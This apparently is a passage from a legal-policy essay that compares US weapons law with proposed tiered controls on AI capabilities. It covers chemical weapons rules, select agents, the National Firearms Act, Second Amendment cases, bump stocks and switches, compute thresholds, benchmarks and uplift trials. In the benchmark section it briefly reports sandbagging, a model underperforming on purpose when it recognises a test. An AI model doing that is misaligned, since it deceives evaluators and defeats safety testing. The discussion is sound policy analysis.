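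The treaty also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. A plant generally has to declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that such plants can make scheduled chemicals. The treaty therefore monitors the capacity to produce a weapon before anyone has produced one.

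Lists this large need constant upkeep. Many entries cover whole families of related compounds. By the end of 2023, countries had declared 2,236 separate scheduled chemicals, including 84 new to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024).

### Select agents and the people who handle them

In addition to the general ban in section 175, the United States restricts who may have certain dangerous germs and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of these "select agents", which includes those that could pose a severe threat to public health. A laboratory must register before it can hold one.

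Possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show any plan to hurt people. A supplier faces the same penalty for sending one to a laboratory that the supplier has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. The law also bars some people from handling select agents at all. The list resembles the one for guns, with additions such as members of terrorist organisations and most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism.

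Even in a registered laboratory, each person who needs access goes through an FBI check, called a security risk assessment. The resulting approval lasts at most three years.

Since 2012 the rules have put the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, including anthrax, plague and Ebola, in a group called Tier 1. In addition to the FBI check, the laboratory must assess for itself whether a person is suitable before granting access to these agents, and keep assessing them afterwards. It must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or colleagues. At least three physical barriers must surround the agent, and guards or police should be able to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes unless the barriers can delay an intruder for longer.

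The emphasis on staff is largely a response to the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory and was authorized to work with it. Ivins died in 2008 without a trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the origin of the spores could not be determined from the scientific evidence alone. If the FBI was right, a criminal-record check would not have stopped him, and this is the argument for continuing to monitor staff after they pass one.

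In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man for possessing ricin, a poison from castor beans, without registration. Ricin was on the select agent list, but the criminal statute referred to two numbered sections of the regulations and ricin was in a different one. Congress corrected the reference in 2019. The purpose rule in section 175 did not have this gap because it does not depend on a list.

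### Bond v. United States

Purpose rules have the opposite fault, as a case that reached the Supreme Court shows. In 2006 Carol Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She got toxic chemicals, some of them online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, doorknob and mailbox. The Washington Post counted 24 attempts, but the friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

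Local prosecutors did not pursue charges and suggested that the friend call federal officials. Postal inspectors then put the friend's home under surveillance and identified Bond. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a good case under the plain words of the statute. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* explains, a toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and Bond's purpose was not peaceful. The appeals court upheld the conviction, though it observed that the law made every kitchen cupboard in America "a potential chemical weapons cache".

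In June 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress had passed the law to carry out a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism. Ordinary assaults are a matter for the states, and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to take them over without a clear sign. The government's reading would have made it a federal offence "to poison goldfish", a phrase quoted in *Chemical Weapons Treaty Does Not Apply to Petty Crimes* (Liptak, 2014).

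Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond, and would have held that Congress had no power to punish her under the treaty. Scalia complained that the majority had rewritten the law and that nobody could now tell exactly what it prohibited. Under the majority's reading, section 229 covers a terrorist with sarin but not a jealous spouse with a skin irritant. Scalia's complaint was fair, though, because the opinion gives no dose or number of victims at which a poisoning becomes chemical warfare.

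In practice, such overreach was rare. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) notes that prosecutors had brought only a handful of cases under section 229, most of them over crimes such as terrorist plots. The Court also thought Pennsylvania's laws were adequate for an assault like this one, although local prosecutors had declined to use them.

Nobody doubted that Bond meant harm, but the purpose rule failed because it did not distinguish degrees of harm, so it put a burnt thumb in the same class as a gas attack. A rule of this kind can cover poisons not yet invented, as it did with the Novichoks, but it needs a minimum level of severity to exclude minor cases. It also needs evidence of intent. Bond's repeated visits to the same mailbox provided ample evidence, but a person who has bought a chemical and not yet used it may leave none, and the government then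 has to argue intent from the chemical's type and quantity.

### Capabilities as precursors and pathogens

An absolute ban suits things that no private person has a good reason to possess, and few AI capabilities are like that. An AI model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity would be useful to a terrorist, but it would also help a company choose next winter's flu vaccine. It is more like thiodiglycol or a culture of plague bacteria than a nuclear bomb, so the exceptions in this part of the law are a better guide to regulating it than the bans.

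Much of the purpose rule already applies to AI use. Someone who uses AI to make, or try to make, a pathogen as a weapon commits the same crime under section 175 as someone who uses a textbook. But the section covers organisms, toxins and delivery systems, so a design that exists only as a computer file probably falls outside it unless it is part of an attempt or conspiracy. A control on the AI capability itself would have to apply before anyone tries to make a weapon.

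Under a scheme modelled on the select agent rules, an institution would register for access to a biological design capability, and its staff would pass individual checks. The developer would commit an offence by supplying the capability to a customer it had reason to believe was unregistered. This rule suits a company that runs a model on its own computers and knows which account each request comes from. As with Tier 1 agents, the checks should continue after a user gets access.

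The test of type and quantity applies only partly to AI. Type is easier to check, because a reviewer could compare a laboratory's requests with its registered project and ask why a team working on wheat disease needs help with a human virus. Quantity works best as a test for large chemical attacks, which take kilograms of material or more, because a factory that diverts that much is likely to have a gap in its accounts. It is a poor measure of AI use, because a user who wants a dangerous design may need only one good answer, while a vaccine company may need thousands.

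## What puts a weapon in one tier, and how well the lines hold

Sorting AI capabilities the way the law sorts weapons requires knowing what put each weapon in its tier. Congress never wrote down a general rule. People who debate gun laws usually appeal to how much harm one use can do, how easily a person can hide the weapon, whether civilians have a use for it, how hard it is to defend against, or how many people already own one. Each of these criteria explains some of the placements, but none explains the placement of every familiar weapon.

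### Testing the possible rules

Harm per use predicts a weapon's tier at the extremes, since a nuclear bomb kills more people than a rifle, but predicts it badly in between. A silencer harms nobody by itself, yet Congress put it in the same law as machine guns. The .50 calibre rifle is powerful but still in the open tier, and Giffords notes that bills to restrict it have failed in Congress several times since 1999. Federal law also puts both .22 and .38 calibre handguns in the open tier, although Blocher and Buccafusco's *Technologies of Violence* cites research that found attacks with .38s more than twice as deadly as attacks with .22s.

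Total harm doesn't explain the tiers either. Handguns need no federal registration, but Halbrook (2025), in *The Power to Tax, The Second Amendment*, cites FBI figures for 2000 to 2024 that attribute 161,345 murders to handguns and 8,666 to rifles of every kind.

Handguns are also the main problem for a rule based on concealment. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, prison inmates told researchers that they preferred concealable, large-calibre guns, and over three quarters of the guns that ATF traced in 1994 were handguns. If concealment decided the tier, pistols would rank above short-barrelled rifles, and cannons would rank near the bottom.

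Civilian use explains a weapon's tier better, and one part of the NFA depends on it directly. A 12-gauge shotgun has a bore of about 0.73 inches, wide enough to make it a destructive device, but the law exempts shotguns suited to sport. In 1994 ATF decided that the Street Sweeper, a shotgun with a 12-round revolving drum, had no sporting purpose and reclassified it as a destructive device. Civilian use also explains why quarries can get dynamite.

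Silencers are the awkward case. Halbrook notes that an American academy of ear, nose and throat doctors endorsed them in 2024 as a way to prevent hearing loss, and that 41 states allow hunters to use them. In Finland, anyone with a gun licence can buy one without further permission. The Finnish example somewhat overstates the case for easier access, because a Finnish buyer has already passed a stricter check than an American needs for a rifle. Still, it is hard to argue that silencers have less civilian use than .50 calibre rifles.

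Sorting weapons by how hard they are to defend against also gives odd results. Police soft body armour stops most pistol bullets but few rifle bullets, yet ordinary rifles are in the open tier. No private person may hold the smallpox virus without government authority, even though there is an effective vaccine. The rule makes more sense if it includes the time and cost of the defence, since vaccinating a country takes far longer than starting an outbreak.

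The number of existing owners explains why Congress left pistols out of the stricter tier in 1934, but it can't explain where the other lines fall. Silencers are regulated more strictly than .50 calibre rifles, even though the millions of registered silencers almost certainly outnumber those rifles.

The NFA's drafting history makes it hard to believe that Congress weighed all these things together, as a defender of the present law could argue.

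### How pistols left the 1934 bill

Attorney General Homer Cummings took the bill to a House committee in April 1934, while the bank robber John Dillinger was on the run. The first draft covered pistols, revolvers, shotguns with barrels under 16 inches, any other concealable gun, silencers for concealable guns, and machine guns, but it did not mention rifles. It was fairly clearly meant to control concealable guns and automatic ones.

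Pistols were central to the bill. Joseph Keenan, an assistant attorney general, told the committee that raids on gangsters usually turned up a machine gun and always turned up several pistols or other easily hidden guns. But millions of law-abiding people also owned pistols. Milton Reckord of the National Rifle Association warned that the bill would turn 15 million sportsmen into criminals, and compared it to Prohibition. He offered to drop his opposition if the committee deleted the words "pistols and revolvers". A compromise draft exempted only .22 calibre pistols, which Keenan thought less formidable, but in the end Congress left out all pistols.

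Harold Knutson, a congressman from a deer-hunting part of Minnesota, asked Cummings to add rifles with barrels under 18 inches to the bill because he wanted to protect longer ones. As Halbrook reconstructs it, the fixed length would stop officials from treating a deer rifle as a concealable gun. Cummings had no objection. When Congress later removed pistols from the bill, it left the short rifles in, although they are harder to hide than pistols. The law therefore covered medium-sized guns but not smaller or larger ones.

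The silencer clause in the first draft covered only silencers for concealable guns. A later draft extended it to all silencers, with no recorded explanation. Halbrook found no example of a crime committed with a silencer in the 166 pages of hearings. One congressman remarked in passing that a man who carried one would have an unlawful purpose.

Halbrook is a gun-rights lawyer who wrote the article to get both items out of the NFA, and one committee's silence does not prove that there was no reason to include them. One possible reason is that a sawn-off rifle is more powerful than most pistols and still fits under a coat. But Congress treated the length limit as adjustable. In 1936 it lowered the limit to 16 inches for .22 rifles, to spare two or three manufacturers, and in 1960 it did the same for other rifles because several popular sporting models were slightly too short. Cummings also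 thought the lines made little sense. In 1937 he asked why people should have to register a shotgun of less than 18 inches but not one of 19, and why automatic pistols were exempt. He proposed registering every gun, but Congress refused.

The restricted tier was nearly a ban at first. Congress set the $200 tax to match the average price of a machine gun. Keenan reported in November 1935 that owners had registered 26,670 weapons, including only 561 silencers. Of 6,935 transfers, all but six went to government bodies. Inflation slowly made the tax affordable for many people. The number of NFA weapons made by licensed American manufacturers rose from 79,862 in 2000 to 560,170 in 2022, according to ATF.

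An AI law that copied the weapons tiers would copy these accidents too. Lawmakers could reuse procedures such as registration and inspection, but they would have to write their own rule for what belongs in each tier.

### Dangerous, unusual or in common use

The Second Amendment limits what Congress and the states can restrict, so courts need their own test for which weapons are protected. The Supreme Court addressed this in *United States v. Miller* (1939), a case about an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun. A trial judge had dismissed the charge against Jack Miller and Frank Layton, but the Supreme Court reinstated it because it had no evidence that such a gun was useful to a militia or was ordinary military equipment. The defence lawyers had filed no brief and did not attend the argument. Miller died before the case resumed and Layton pleaded guilty, so no court heard evidence on the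 point.

Taken literally, *Miller* would reverse the tiers, giving machine guns more protection than deer rifles because they are more useful to a militia. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which recognised an individual right to own guns, Justice Antonin Scalia called that reading "startling". He wrote that the Second Amendment protects weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. Under his reading, the government might be able to ban the M-16, even though a modern militia would need such weapons.

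*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) added a historical test. A government that restricts protected conduct must show that its law fits the country's tradition of regulating guns, and it can't justify the law by the number of lives it would save. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) relaxed this test a little. The Court voted 8–1 to uphold a gun ban for people under certain domestic-violence orders, and said that a modern law must match the principles behind old laws but doesn't have to match any one of them exactly.

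"Common use" is a troublesome standard because the law itself affects how common a weapon becomes. The 1934 tax and the 1986 freeze kept machine guns rare, so courts can now call them unusual. Halbrook asks whether a weapon should lose protection if it is rare only because of the NFA.

The same circle can favour manufacturers. In his *Heller* dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer observed that Congress would have to ban a very dangerous new self-defence weapon immediately, because it would lose the power to do so once the weapon became popular. Blocher and Buccafusco argue that the industry could win constitutional protection for a new model by flooding the market before the government can respond. Timing has also mattered for semi-automatic rifles, which fire one shot per trigger pull. A 1994 federal law banned the manufacture of many such rifles for civilians, but it expired in 2004, four years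 before *Heller*, so the courts never tested it against the individual right.

Courts have not settled how many owners make a weapon common. In a 2016 case about stun guns, Justice Samuel Alito thought 200,000 civilian owners were enough. If that were the minimum, the 532,725 short-barrelled rifles on the federal registry in 2021 would look common, but the roughly 176,000 machine guns available to private buyers would fall just short.

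Gun-rights advocates reply that it makes sense to measure popularity. Lee (2026), in *Supreme Court Poised to Strike “Assault Weapon” Bans*, argues that a government can't ban a class of gun that tens of millions of law-abiding people own for lawful purposes, and cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh's figure of 20 to 30 million AR-15s, the best-selling semi-automatic rifles. They have a point, because when millions of people have kept a weapon for decades, the public has a record of how they use it, which it lacks for a new invention. But a sales figure is a poor substitute for that record, because a manufacturer can sell a million units in a year before anyone has learned much about them.

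Some supporters of gun rights reject the test too. In *From Muskets to Machine Guns?*, White, a law student, agrees that the test is circular and complains that it leaves a new weapon unprotected while the government keeps that weapon from spreading. White argues that English and early American law punished people who used weapons to terrify the public but did not outlaw types of weapon. If courts accepted this argument, they would keep many person rules for portable arms but few item rules, and most of the NFA's classes would be in doubt.

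The Supreme Court heard challenges to AR-15 bans in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois, on 2 December 2026. *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case* (Cruise, 2026) reports that the Trump administration supported the challengers and argued that the rifles are too popular to be "unusual". Chief Justice John Roberts criticized the common-use test, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett expressed doubts about both sides. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described the Court as closely divided, but Reason's *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans* (2026) expected the challengers to win. The Court should rule by the summer of 2027.

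A test that puts widely used capabilities in a more lenient tier would be even harder to manage for AI than for weapons, because a company can give millions of people a new capability on the day it releases a model. A regulator would have to classify the capability before release or let its wide use determine the tier.

### Products built beside the line

The 16-inch limit for rifle barrels has shaped the market. Many manufacturers sell rifles with barrels of exactly 16 inches. Others fit a 14.5-inch barrel and permanently attach a muzzle device that brings the total to 16, which satisfies the law because the attachment counts as part of the barrel.

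The stabilising brace offered a way around the rifle rules because Congress had taken pistols out of the bill. The law restricts short barrels on rifles, which it defines partly by their design for firing from the shoulder, but not on pistols. An AR-15 pistol with a 10-inch barrel is therefore treated as an ordinary gun until someone adds a shoulder stock, which makes it a short-barrelled rifle. In 2012 an inventor designed a brace that straps to the forearm so that a disabled shooter could control a heavy pistol with one hand. ATF agreed that adding the brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. But a brace also works quite well against the shoulder, and manufacturers sold millions of them.

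ATF tried to close the gap in January 2023 with a rule that classed many braced pistols as short-barrelled rifles. Owners applied to register about 250,000 guns, a small share of the total, before a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in June 2024. When ATF stopped enforcing registration for short-barrelled rifles in October 2026, buyers in most states lost the main legal reason to choose a brace over a stock.

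Bump stocks are a borderline case under the definition of a machine gun. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth within the stock. The shooter holds the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Each shot drives the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the forward push then presses the trigger against the finger again. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to fire about nine shots per second at a concert crowd, in the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history.

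ATF had told manufacturers that bump stocks were not machine guns, but in December 2018 it reversed itself and banned them. The Supreme Court overturned the ban by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* on 14 June 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the trigger still resets before each shot, so a rifle with a bump stock doesn't meet the statute's requirement that a machine gun fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". He added that even if it did, it would not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward.

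In May 2026 ATF removed the bump-stock language from its regulations. ATF estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the change would allow at least $20.5 million of sales a year, based on 62,084 devices at about $330 each. People who had surrendered some 965 bump stocks could ask for them back. ATF listed no costs, so it put no figure on the risk of another shooting like the one in Las Vegas. The rule does not settle the status of mechanical bump stocks, which use a spring or motor to do some of the shooter's work.

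Congress could replace the trigger test with a maximum rate of fire. That would catch the bump stock, but manufacturers would soon sell something that fired slightly below the limit, and a practised shooter can fire an ordinary rifle very quickly by hand. Manufacturers can also get around rules based on what a product is designed to do, as the brace did by passing such a test. When a statute carries prison terms, courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in the owner's favour. The Supreme Court did this in 1992, when it decided that a kit for building either a pistol or a rifle was not a short-barrelled rifle.

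Exact definitions can also catch things that hardly matter. One federal defendant made two silencers out of toilet-paper tubes and stuffing from old toy animals. Nobody showed that he meant to use them in a crime, but an appeals court ruled that the trial judge was wrong to give him probation when the sentencing guidelines called for at least 27 months in prison.

### Crimes with registered weapons

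Registered machine guns are rarely used in violent crime. GunCite, a gun-rights website, reported at least two homicides committed with legally owned automatic weapons since 1934, one of them by a police officer in Dayton, Ohio. Owners had registered over 240,000 machine guns by 1995, about half of them in private hands.

The federal government publishes no count of such killings, so two is a minimum, but the rate is still far lower than for ordinary guns. If private owners had held 120,000 machine guns for only 20 years, two killings would come to one a year for every 1.2 million guns. Americans own roughly 400 million guns of all kinds and committed 20,958 gun homicides in 2021, or about one for every 19,000 guns. The gap would still be wide if the true number of machine-gun killings were ten times higher.

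Silencers have a similar record, with far more owners. Registrations rose from 285,087 in 2011 to 2,664,774 in 2021. Ronald Turk, an ATF official, wrote in 2017 that over the previous ten years the agency had recommended an average of 44 defendants a year for prosecution over silencers, only about six of whom had earlier felony convictions. Paul Clark searched reported federal cases from 1995 to 2004 and found only two in which someone had used a silencer in a murder. Reported cases are an incomplete sample, and a silencer might help a killer avoid arrest, but there is no sign of a large problem in these figures.

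These figures show that people who register weapons seldom commit crimes with them, but not that registration is the reason. Someone who completes the paperwork and pays $30,000 for an old machine gun probably had little interest in armed robbery to begin with. Because of the freeze, nobody has seen what would happen if the same procedure applied to new machine guns at $1,500 each.

Criminals may also prefer pistols. The Small Arms Survey (2014) studied guns that police had seized in eight American cities and towns and found a negligible number of machine guns, legal or illegal. We would expect this if the controls were working, but also if most criminals had no use for a large automatic weapon.

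Silencers may soon provide better evidence of whether registration prevents crime, because buyers in most states no longer need to register them. If crimes with silencers stay rare as ownership grows, registration was probably doing little to prevent them. A rise in these crimes would be harder to interpret, because the tax cut in January and the end of the approval process both made silencers easier to buy.

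### Conversion devices

The machine guns that police now encounter most often are ordinary pistols converted with a "switch". This coin-sized part fits on the back of a Glock-style handgun and makes it fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger. An auto sear does the same for an AR-15. Either part counts as a machine gun by itself, so the 1986 freeze bans private possession of new ones, but people make and sell them illegally, some with 3D printers.

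ATF itself recovered 5,454 conversion devices from 2017 through 2021, according to The Trace (2023), 570 percent more than in the previous five years. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* gives yearly figures for a different measure, the suspected devices that police recovered and submitted for tracing:

| Year | Conversion devices traced |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 658 |
| 2020 | 148 |
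| 2021 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 5,816 |

The rise is real but probably smaller than it looks. ATF thinks police have become better at recognising the devices, which an untrained officer could easily mistake for ordinary gun parts. CBS News reported that the agency added a separate tracing category for them in 2023, the year with the biggest jump. North Dakota, with fewer than 800,000 people, accounts for 980 of the 11,088 devices, almost as many as Texas, which suggests that a few large seizures can distort the count. However, the figures may also miss many devices, because police do not send in every one they find. Even in 2023, conversion devices were equal to only about 1 percent of the 515,121 crime-gun traces that ATF recorded.

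Later seizures suggest that the supply has kept growing. In November 2026, the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 switches (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*), more than police traced in the whole country in 2019.

The number of deaths is much less certain. The Crime Prevention Research Center, a group sympathetic to gun rights, searched for murders committed with switch-equipped guns between 2021 and May 2026 and found 20 incidents with 43 deaths (Weingarten (2026), in *CPRC*). The group acknowledged that it might have missed some, and it probably missed many, because no federal database records them and news reports often don't describe the gun's parts. The search also left out people who survived. Still, the known deaths are a tiny share of American gun homicides. A converted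 pistol is also so hard to control that many of its bullets miss the target, though they may hit someone else.

A person who buys a switch avoids the fingerprints, the wait and the high price of a registered machine gun. The spread of switches shows that strict control of finished machine guns achieves less when a cheap part can turn a common pistol into one. It is not evidence that ATF is approving the wrong buyers. Prison terms of up to ten years have not stopped the trade, though it might have been larger without them.

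Some states have responded by acting against the pistol itself. Minnesota and Delaware are suing Glock over designs they consider too easy to convert; Delaware's attorney general filed in October 2026 (Reynolds (2026), in *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*). Since 1 July 2026, California has barred dealers from selling Glock-style handguns, although current owners may keep theirs or sell them to private buyers through a gun shop. The Justice Department sued California the same day, arguing that the ban violates the Second Amendment (Rosales (2026), in *California Bans Glock-Style Handguns as DOJ Sues Over Switch Conversion Law*). California's rule classifies a gun by what a buyer could easily turn it into, which gets closer to the source of the problem. But it restricts one of the country's most popular handguns for everyone, including the great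 majority of owners who will never fit a switch. That popularity is the strongest argument against the ban under *Heller*.

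## Capability thresholds as the counterpart of a weapon class

An ATF examiner can check whether a rifle is a machine gun by loading it, pulling the trigger once and counting the shots. A tiered AI law would need a definition that works about as well, so that developers know before release which capabilities require approval. Legislators and companies have tried four measures: the computing power used to train a model, its test scores, how much it helps people in controlled trials, and risk categories that developers write for themselves.

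### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. For most language models, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations.

That model would fall just under the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer calculates the total, notifies the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and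 also counts later rounds of training. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Both laws require developers to take steps such as managing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, and neither limits who may use the model. They resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that large chemical plants must declare themselves because of what they could make. OpenAI keeps these legal rules separate from its own. In May 2026 it published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's risk thresholds do not depend on the compute thresholds set by law.

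Compute is attractive to a legislator because a developer can calculate it before training begins and nobody has to test anything dangerous. But it measures how much work went into a model, which has become a weaker guide to how dangerous the model is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, illustrates this with SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That autumn OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A model of this kind also does better when it has longer to think, and a measure of training compute doesn't capture that improvement.

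The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is a starker example. It roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding, but its base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, counting only the parameters active for each token. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold. Models that specialise in genetic sequences can be smaller still. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for them at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one.

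A compute threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper. A number chosen to capture the next generation of frontier models ends up covering ordinary ones, so SB 1047's sponsors had to add a condition that training cost at least $100 million. Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include generating artificial training text, failed training runs, or learning that continues after release. They expect some developers to keep models just under the threshold. Rifle makers have likewise designed around the 16-inch barrel limit, but barrel length is easier to measure than compute.

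### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can grade, so it comes closer to measuring a dangerous ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. A statute could set a threshold score on a test like this, and a government laboratory could check the developer's result.

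A capability threshold set as a pass mark on a fixed test would soon be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's new model, Astra, had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test therefore cannot distinguish Astra from a stronger model. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, where a model has already seen test material in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and based its decision on all of this evidence.

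Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, but poor testing has the opposite effect. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques a determined user would try, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the abilities OpenAI studies, because it could invalidate the other test results.

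Developers run most of these tests themselves, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. The public currently depends on the same companies for much of what it knows about these risks. Requiring developers to test their models with outside testers would reduce this problem, though the testers would still need the developers' cooperation to get the best performance out of a model.

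OpenAI has proposed a more general measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says perplexity would be one measure of when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, and did not give an exact threshold. Perplexity may be harder to max out than an exam, but it tracks general ability, so it can't distinguish a model that is good at virology from one that is good at law.

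### Measured uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. It is the closest of the four measures to what a legislator cares about. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with an AI model and one with only the internet, and comparing the results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one.

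*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on five laboratory tasks that together approximate building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

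Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the internet group's completion rate to about 13 percent, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only about one time in four, by a standard power calculation. For an 80 percent chance of detection, AI would have had to raise completion to about 22 percent, more than triple the internet group's rate. "No significant uplift" therefore rules out a very large effect on novices, but not a smaller one that would still worry a government.

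The AI group did, however, do better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 percent of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered novices or more than doubled their chance of getting a step right. A regulator whose threshold was a doubling could not have determined whether these models met it.

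The trial also shows that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people in the laboratory, since models that outscored virologists on written questions did not turn many beginners into competent technicians. Trials that test only written work tend to produce more alarming results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent of the available marks, and those with the model averaged 63 percent. But a good plan is only the first step, and someone with no laboratory experience can write one that scores well.

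Uplift trials are also slow. Recruiting people, training them in laboratory safety and analysing the results takes most of a year, so a law based on measured uplift would always be classifying outdated models. Regulators could use trials to calibrate quicker tests, but they would then depend on those tests for each new release.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a capability stays above the threshold even if every rival now offers it. If the comparison were with today's tools, a model's uplift would fall whenever a competitor released something similar. A regulator that used today's tools as the baseline would recreate the circularity of the "common use" test in gun law. A 2021 baseline avoids this, but could leave a licence requirement in place for help that anyone can get elsewhere.

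### The developers' own thresholds

The leading developers combine all these kinds of evidence and judge the result against capability thresholds, stated levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards begin. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and have two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025.

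| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. Novel weapons: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the work without people | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
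| Cyber | No threshold in this policy | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Can replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a strong "mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |

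An examiner can count the shots a gun fires, but these thresholds use the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which require judgement. The company that wants to sell the model makes that judgement. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The wording also changes often. Anthropic clarified the definition of that threshold in April and revised the one for novel weapons in May. Congress, by comparison, has kept the core definition of a machine gun since 1934.

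The companies deal with uncertainty partly by acting before it is resolved. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's use as an agent. Anthropic had similarly turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them. This reverses the burden of proof in gun law, where a prosecutor has to show that a weapon was a machine gun. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability might be enough to trigger a licence requirement, but it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

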